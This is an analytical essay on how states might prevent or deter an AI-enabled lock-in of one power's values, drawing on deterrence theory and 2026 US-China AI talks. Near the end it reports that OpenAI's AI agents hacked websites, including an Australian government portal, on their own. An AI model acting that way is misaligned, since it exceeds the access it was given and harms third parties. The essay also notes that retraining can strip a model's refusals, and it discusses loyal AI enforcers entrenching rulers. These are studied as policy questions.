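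Peace is also easier if two rivals together are worth more than either would be alone. In one of Wiseman's examples, two companies sell at opposite ends of a market and each serves the customers nearest to it. Together they can earn twice as much as either could alone, so neither gains much by ruining the other. The same might be true of two governments if each governed its own people much better than the other would.

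Wiseman finds that the possibility of new competitors can help existing companies keep the peace. A newcomer might take on a single survivor but would hesitate to take on several companies at once, so a company that has ruined all its rivals can't be sure of keeping its monopoly. Conquerors have usually had the same problem, since new challengers appear after the old ones are gone. A lock-in would remove this reason for restraint by keeping newcomers out permanently.

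The prediction of inevitable war holds only for very patient countries. When patience is limited, Krainin and Wiseman find that peace is easier to keep if countries are equally strong, or if something preserves whatever inequalities exist. They also find that the number of countries has no consistent effect on peace. Wagner disagrees on both points. He finds that systems with three actors are the most stable, and that among peaceful distributions of power, unequal ones are more stable.

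Chance may explain part of the disagreement about inequality. If luck can make a weak state strong, the stronger state has reason to attack before that happens. Inequality is therefore safe only when something keeps it in place. The American practice of admitting free and slave states in pairs kept the two sides balanced for decades. A race for advanced AI would make a balance harder to maintain, because a single breakthrough could change the order of the competitors.

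### Several rivals and nobody willing to act

A coalition may also fail because each member hopes that another will do the work, a problem game theorists call a volunteer's dilemma. Suppose A is close to a lock-in and any one of its rivals could stop it. The rival that acts loses 6, and every rival loses 10 if nobody acts. A lone rival would act, since 6 is less than 10, but if there are two, each would prefer the other to do it.

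If the rivals are alike and can't coordinate, each acts just often enough to leave the others indifferent between acting and waiting. With two rivals, the expected loss from waiting is 10 times the chance that the other does nothing. This equals 6, the loss from acting, when each does nothing 60 per cent of the time, so the chance that neither acts is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent. With three rivals, the chance that both of the others do nothing must be 60 per cent, so each does nothing about 77 per cent of the time and the chance that nobody acts rises to 46 per cent.

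For n rivals, with a cost of acting c and a loss L, the chance that nobody acts is

(c / L)^(n / (n − 1)).

A larger loss makes inaction much less likely:

| Number of rivals | Nobody acts if the loss is 10 | Nobody acts if the loss is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 36% | 1% |
| 3 | 46% | 3% |
| 5 | 53% | 6% |

If rivals dread lock-in and can stop it with little harm to themselves, at least one of them will almost certainly act. If stopping A means risking a nuclear war, the harm they expect from acting comes closer to the harm they expect from lock-in, and inaction becomes likely again. In the earlier sabotage example, A bid for dominance whenever its chance of success exceeded one in six, and a 46 per cent chance that nobody interferes is well above that. More rivals therefore make a preventive attack less likely and lock-in more likely.

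If three rivals can make an agreement, they can split the burden of acting and lose 2 each. Without an agreement, each loses 6 on average, whether it acts or waits. But even with an agreement, each would still like to leave its share to the other two. France, Britain and the Soviet Union had this problem in the 1930s, when each hoped that the others would bear most of the burden of stopping Germany.

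Real rivals also differ. The one with the most to lose, or the easiest means of acting, is the obvious volunteer, and the others may safely leave it to stop A. A can exploit this by making a generous offer to that rival and ignoring the rest. A rival whose values are close to A's won't volunteer. If stopping A takes several rivals at once, each will act only if it trusts the others to join in, so they are back in an assurance game.

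### A surviving power to undo a lock-in

Nuclear powers can safely wait because they have a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate effectively after being attacked. Waiting would be just as safe for B if B could still veto or undo a lock-in after A succeeded. A would then gain little by finishing first, and B would not need to act early.

Such a power could take several forms. The most important AI systems might obey certain commands only with several governments' approval. B might keep a comparable AI, with copies where A couldn't reach them. B's nuclear weapons would also help, though they protect its territory better than its values.

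A threat to undo a lock-in may be safer than a threat to destroy A for attempting one. Schelling warned that if a country threatens all-out retaliation, an enemy that decides to defy the threat has every reason to begin with an all-out strike. He also thought an enemy needs a tolerable alternative to fighting. If B can only reverse the lock-in, A keeps what it had before the attempt and has less reason to disarm B first.

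But B's power to veto a lock-in has to work for as long as A might try to get round it, whereas a nuclear force only has to be able to retaliate soon after an attack. If A has a 1 per cent chance of defeating the veto each year, the chance that it still works is 37 per cent after a century and less than 1 per cent after five centuries. B would have to keep improving the veto to keep up with A's technology.

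People can also abuse a veto. In the eighteenth century a single deputy could block the business of the whole Polish parliament, and foreign powers bribed deputies to do so. This helped keep Poland too weak to reform or defend itself. If every government could veto everything, the existing order would itself become hard to change. A veto limited to steps that would remove the veto would avoid most of the problem, though governments would argue about which steps those were.

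A fragile deterrent may make conventional war less likely. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) models one side's incentive to launch a nuclear first strike as dependent on the other's second-strike capability. When that incentive is strong, conventional war becomes much less likely, presumably because neither side dares to start a small war that could tempt someone to launch. If B's veto were similarly fragile, A and B might handle ordinary disputes very carefully and fight fewer wars, but if the veto failed, the result could be permanent.

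### Defences that also disarm

A missile shield protects its owner's way of life, but it can also take away the rival's means of retaliation. Suppose B has 500 nuclear warheads and A builds a shield that stops 90 per cent of them. If B launches all 500, 50 get through and destroy A's main cities. If A strikes first and destroys 450 on the ground, B can launch only 50, and 5 get through. The shield therefore protects A much better if A attacks first than if it waits.

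B can make the same calculation and has reason to act before the shield is ready. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

If both sides had perfect defences, each could keep its own values and neither could impose them on the other. The danger comes when only one side has such defences. In 1986 President Reagan offered to share American missile defences with the Soviet Union, but Gorbachev did not believe him, pointing out that the United States would not share even dairy equipment.

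Governments can avoid some of this danger by choosing what to protect. If A protects its missiles but leaves its cities exposed, both A and B can still retaliate. Similarly, B could concentrate on protecting its power to undo a lock-in and leave its most advanced AI project open to interference.

Defences against persuasion have a similar double effect inside a country. Suppose B's government installs AI filters that block A's propaganda. The filters protect citizens from manipulation, but they also let the government decide which arguments citizens hear. If the government also blocks criticism of itself, it has used a defence against A's values to lock in its own.

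Many scholars consider the world safer when defence has the advantage. In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, however, Trager (2024) argues that a greater advantage for the attacker can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions. Lock-in may be such a case, since MAIM relies on AI projects being easy to sabotage.

### One protector and the struggle to control it

Scholars have argued for decades over whether peace is more likely when power is evenly distributed or when one side clearly has more of it. Powell (1996) lists the historian Geoffrey Blainey and the political scientist A. F. K. Organski among those who favour preponderance. The extreme form of preponderance is a single protector.

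The best argument for a protector is that a balance has to hold every year. If a balance has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down each year, it has about a 40 per cent chance of breaking down within fifty years. Suppose setting up a protector carries a 30 per cent risk that the wrong people end up in charge, and no risk after that. The protector is then safer if the rivalry would otherwise last more than about 35 years.

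This argument assumes that the yearly danger never falls. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves every ten years, the balance has about an 82 per cent chance of never failing, which is higher than the protector's 70 per cent. The danger might fall this way if governments learned to monitor each other, or if each acquired a reliable power to undo a lock-in. It might also rise as the technology improved.

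The protector would probably remain risky after its first day, too. Instead of competing with each other directly, rivals would compete to control the protector, and that control would be worth far more than control of any one country. They would have reason to start before the protector existed, since whoever controlled it first might keep control permanently.

Sharing control among several people or governments would recreate the balance of power inside the protector. On a council of five, any three members could expel the other two, and then two of those three could expel the third. Members have reason to refuse the first expulsion, much as B has reason to rescue C, but only if they have time to foresee the second.

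After Stalin died in 1953, a collective leadership took over the Soviet Union. Within months it had arrested the police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, and by 1958 Nikita Khrushchev had pushed aside his main rivals. Khrushchev's colleagues were able to remove him in 1964 because the army and the security police did not defend him, but they could not have done so if he had commanded loyal AI enforcers.

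## Assurances that could remove the motive to act first

Rivals who don't want to hand power to a protector could try to reassure each other instead. Schelling compares them to two business partners who slightly distrust each other and keep two padlocks on their shared vault, so that neither can empty it alone. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because only then can they do business together.

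### Giving up the power to surprise

A state can sometimes make itself safer by giving up a weapon. Suppose that in Schelling's original example, where peace is worth 1 and a successful surprise attack 0.5, A has a 60 per cent chance of attacking irrationally or by accident and B has a 20 per cent chance. Holding back is then worth 0.1 to B and attacking 0.2, so B attacks. A foresees this and attacks too, and both get 0.

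Schelling then supposes that B visibly gives up its ability to surprise A, so that attacking is worth 0 to B whatever A does. B would rather hold back, and A no longer has to attack in self-defence. The chance that neither side attacks rises from zero to about one in three, although A is as unreliable as before.

This works only if A can see what B has given up. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "open skies", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would photograph each other's military sites from the air. Schelling thought the plan was unusual because it would assure an enemy "through his own eyes" that nobody was preparing to attack him. He also thought a richer side might sensibly pay to improve its rival's warning system, because a rival with a poor one feels less secure and has more false alarms. But he warned that some technical improvements would lead a government to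 accept more false alarms, which would make both sides less safe.

If B feared a lock-in by its rival, A, A could let B's inspectors into its data centres and pay for their equipment. B would then worry less about a sudden bid for dominance. But it might still worry that A would do as it liked after openly becoming stronger, and inspections would only show B more clearly that it was falling behind.

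### Signals that an aggressive state would also send

It is harder for A to convince B that A would leave it alone even after gaining the power to destroy it. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could do this. They recommend that it consider "restraint", a policy of refusing to threaten another country's survival. They argue that this would serve America's own interests, since even a preventive war that it won would probably do it great harm. The policy would have to cover American companies too, because rivals may not distinguish them from the government. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

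A's good behaviour today may be weak evidence of how it will behave later, because other countries can still punish it for behaving badly. They can't once A has a decisive strategic advantage, and a penalty that looks huge now may be trivial to a country that AI has made enormously rich. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. They also describe a type-shift problem, in which A may become more aggressive because new leaders take over or existing leaders change their minds as dominance comes within reach.

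Their appendix includes a condition for the second problem. Let p be the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive before it gains its advantage, c the cost of a preventive war to B, and V_B what B loses if A tramples it. B holds back only if

p ≤ c / V_B.

Suppose B would lose 10 by going to war and 100 if A trampled it. B can then accept up to a 10 per cent chance that A turns aggressive. If A will hold three elections before it gains its advantage, and each has a 4 per cent chance of bringing an aggressive government to power, the combined chance is 11.5 per cent. B therefore attacks, even if it fully trusts A's present leaders. If being trampled would be permanent, and this raises B's loss to 1,000, B can accept only a 1 per cent chance.

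A can try to win B's trust by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest follow the political scientist Kai Quek in distinguishing four kinds of costly signal:

| Signal | When A pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | Later, and only if A breaks its word | A public promise that would damage A's reputation if A broke it |
| **Sunk cost** | Now, whatever A does later | Building a base abroad to show that A will defend an ally |
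| **Installment cost** | Later, whatever A does | Maintaining that base |
| **Reducible cost** | Now, but A gets it back if it keeps its word | Property that a third party holds as a deposit |

Sunk costs fail to reassure B because an aggressive A gains more from being believed than a restrained A does. The model in the appendix shows this, here with invented numbers. B attacks unless A first makes a sacrifice to show its good intentions. A would lose 10 in a preventive war. An aggressive A would gain 50 by using its advantage, and a restrained A would gain nothing.

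A restrained A will sacrifice at most 10, because that is all it would lose in the war. An aggressive A will sacrifice up to 60, because it avoids the war and can take the 50 later. So a sacrifice large enough to deter an aggressive state is at least six times the largest one a restrained state would make. If B demanded a sacrifice of 30, only an aggressive state would make it. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

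Tying hands works differently because A incurs a penalty only if it tramples B. If the penalty is at least 50, even an aggressive A gains nothing by breaking its word, while a restrained A is never penalized. B can therefore rely on A's promise even though it still can't tell which kind of state A is.

A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, especially if the country gained from it, and foreign governments would no longer be able to punish the United States. Patell and Guest think a dominant America would still lose something by ruling as a tyrant instead of just outgrowing its rivals, but probably not enough to make the promise believable.

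A deposit is a more concrete penalty. A could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could destroy them if A attacked B. Because A could use the chips throughout, it could leave them there indefinitely, whereas with an ordinary deposit it could wait for the deposit's return and then attack. But A might become so rich that it no longer cared about the chips, and Patell and Guest suggest that prized historical artefacts might hold their value better. A might also try to seize the deposit, though it would then have to strike B and the host country at the same time.

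One proposal is to combine several weaker measures in the meantime. The US government could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty and require the president to consult Congress before a first strike. AI developers could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how their systems should behave. Some of these steps could backfire, since special rules for AI weapons might convince a rival that such weapons are coming soon.

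### Making harm impossible

A could also try to make itself unable to trample B, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, A could build only AI systems that lack the most dangerous abilities, or that refuse to use them no matter who gives the order.

Nobody yet knows how to make an AI system refuse reliably, and anyone with access to a model's internal settings can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. Even if A solved this, B would need to verify that the systems it could inspect were harmless and that A had no others. To rule out other systems, B might have to track large amounts of computing hardware all over A's territory.

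Another obstacle is that an AI system which refused to design weapons could still make discoveries in chemistry or engineering that people then used to design them. A could forbid its systems from doing any research with possible military uses, but it would lose much of the benefit of having those systems.

The guarantee also has to survive when AI systems help to build their successors. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same guarantee. However, even a small risk of failure at each handover would add up. If each handover had a 99 per cent chance of preserving the guarantee, it would have about an 82 per cent chance of surviving twenty handovers and about an even chance of surviving seventy.

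A could place similar limits on its weapons. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", which can fire only after an enemy has attacked. Most of A's arsenal would have to work this way, or A could attack with the rest. A would also have reason to look for ways to make its weapons falsely detect an attack. It might be easier to agree on missiles that switch off when they cross a certain border, because they would only have to detect their own location.

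Another possibility is automatic punishment, such as a switch that cuts the power to A's military data centres if A strikes first. The Iran nuclear agreement of 2015 had a somewhat similar mechanism that automatically brought back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to stop them. But an enemy could try to trigger the punishment with a fake signal, so A would agree to a severe punishment only if it was very sure that nobody could fake the signal.

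### How much reassurance is enough

As Patell and Guest argue, partial reassurance may be enough for a rival that doubts whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible or whether the other side would get one. Suppose B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that A would then get it, and a 40 per cent chance that A would use it to trample B. The overall chance of trampling is then 12 per cent, which is above the 10 per cent B can accept in the earlier example. If A's assurances lower the last estimate from 40 to 30 per cent, the overall chance falls to 9 per cent and B holds back. If B were certain that the advantage was possible and that A would get it, A would have to lower the last estimate to 10 per cent.

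Fear of lock-in removes much of this advantage. If B can accept an overall risk of only 1 per cent because the outcome would be permanent, A must lower the last estimate to about 3 per cent, even though B's doubts about the technology are unchanged. That probably requires something much closer to a foreclosure guarantee.

A temporary assurance is also risky for B. If it runs out while A is still far ahead, A can lock in its values the next day, and B will have lost years in which it might have acted.

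### A guarantee that is itself a lock-in

An assurance strong enough to satisfy B forever would itself be a lock-in. It would permanently bar any side from imposing its values on the others, even if later generations disagreed with that rule. Patell and Guest note a related risk, that the technology for locking in respect for sovereignty could also lock in badly chosen or malicious principles. They add that an AI system nobody can modify is dangerous if it goes wrong.

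The best argument for accepting such a guarantee is that it would settle very little. A and B could go on changing their religions, laws and economies, and each would give up only the chance to rule the other. The guarantee would prevent a worldwide lock-in of either side's values, so it might keep more futures open than it closed. Similarly, Germany's constitution has since 1949 barred any amendment that would abolish democracy, so that one majority can't take away the choices of later ones.

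A rule of coexistence protects governments better than it protects the people living under them. The amendment to protect slavery that Congress passed in 1861, a guarantee of this kind, might have reassured slaveholders but offered nothing to the people they enslaved. A worldwide version would also protect a government that used loyal AI systems to make a tyranny permanent at home, and no outsider could ever lawfully intervene.

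Whoever writes the rule would also have to decide what it forbids, including whether A may broadcast its views to B's citizens, and whether A may claim most of the solar system's resources and outgrow B without touching it. Any mistake in these decisions would last as long as the rule.

One compromise would let the parties change the rule only if all of them agreed. A could not drop it alone, and B would be safe as long as A couldn't force B to consent. But the victims of a tyranny would still need their own government to agree to any change, so the guarantee should probably include their right to leave.

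The rule could also expire after a long time unless the parties renewed it. A government that discounts the future by 5 per cent per period would value a share of all benefits guaranteed for fifty periods at 92 per cent of the same share guaranteed forever, but one that discounts by 1 per cent would value it at only about 40 per cent. Most governments would therefore lose little by accepting a long guarantee in place of a permanent one, and their successors could correct its mistakes, though a long guarantee would do much less to reassure a movement that plans centuries ahead.

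### Promising restraint or preparing to survive

Assurances would be easier to give if AI progress were gradual. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no one would gain absolute dominance at any single moment. He worries more about a series of smaller dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen. He therefore rejects deterrence by sabotage and proposes "Resilient Equilibrium".

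The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it wanted to subjugate others. It would also improve its intelligence about foreign AI, invest enough not to fall decisively behind, and make its infrastructure and society much harder to disrupt. Mazarr considers this resilience the most important part. He argues that nuclear peace rested on second-strike capability, and that a standing threat of sabotage reverses this logic.

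Schelling's missile arithmetic supports the emphasis on resilience. Suppose a country needs at least 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying one. If the country has 200, the enemy must fire just over 200 to leave it with too few. If it has 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. An attack on AI data centres would become harder in the same way if many small centres could do the work of a few large ones.

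But some parts of Mazarr's plan conflict. An American programme to avoid falling behind would look to Beijing much like a programme to get ahead. Mazarr also suggests hiding and dispersing AI facilities, which would make it harder for China to verify that the United States was not preparing a bid for dominance. He thinks leaders will notice that progress is gradual and stay calm, but calm rivals might also fail to react to a gradual lock-in.

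Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy is meant to work however fast AI develops. The United States would prepare for any course the transition might take and keep as many long-term options open as possible. It would protect its AI industry and develop ways to counter rivals' fast-changing AI weapons. A country that can survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to act before it happens.

Both strategies, however, are for the United States. If it is already ahead, China is the state most likely to fear a lock-in, and a United States that could withstand anything might frighten China more. If the United States followed Schelling's advice about the padlock, it would want China to be resilient too, and might even help pay for that resilience.

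### The American and Chinese incident channel

The two governments have started with something much more modest. As Presidents Trump and Xi ended a two-day summit in Washington in September 2026, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit had produced no formal AI agreement, though American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. The White House then said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese foreign ministry also said that the leaders had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

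In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and China were still setting up their direct channel on AI. Each side would use it to tell the other quickly about serious incidents involving its most advanced systems, according to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), an article from the Azerbaijani news agency Report. But on 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

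Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards. When asked what these would be, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian article *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

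A channel for governments to explain AI incidents to each other could prevent a war over a hack that neither government intended. OpenAI has admitted that its AI agents hacked into websites on their own, including an Australian government data portal. If American agents did the same to Chinese infrastructure, China might think the attack was deliberate. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, points out that it is unclear how either government would now convince the other that such an attack was unintended. A quick explanation might stop the victim from retaliating, much as a better warning system reduces false alarms.

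The explanation helps less the more often attackers would lie. Suppose China thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an intrusion was deliberate. If the United States always calls to explain an accident, and would make the same call after half of its deliberate attacks, a call lowers China's estimate to about 18 per cent. If it would make that call after every deliberate attack, the estimate stays at 30 per cent. A state planning covert sabotage would therefore have reason to value the channel as a way to disguise its attacks, and both sides would need to support their explanations with evidence, such as the agents' activity logs.

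The channel can't do much to reduce fear of lock-in, because a message about an accident gives no evidence of what its sender would do with a decisive advantage. Keeping humans in charge of AI doesn't solve this problem either, because B would have just as much to fear from A's leaders if they used an AI army under their perfect control to impose their values.

Regular talks might still lead to inspections or more binding commitments, but nobody seems to expect this soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chan thought Trump felt free to allow the talks because Trump was confident the United States was ahead. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI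 Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States had stepped up its efforts to restrict China's access to advanced AI technology in an attempt to stay ahead, and China had threatened countermeasures, as The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The restrictions may slow China's AI programme, but they also give its leaders more reason to expect China to be weaker later than it is now.
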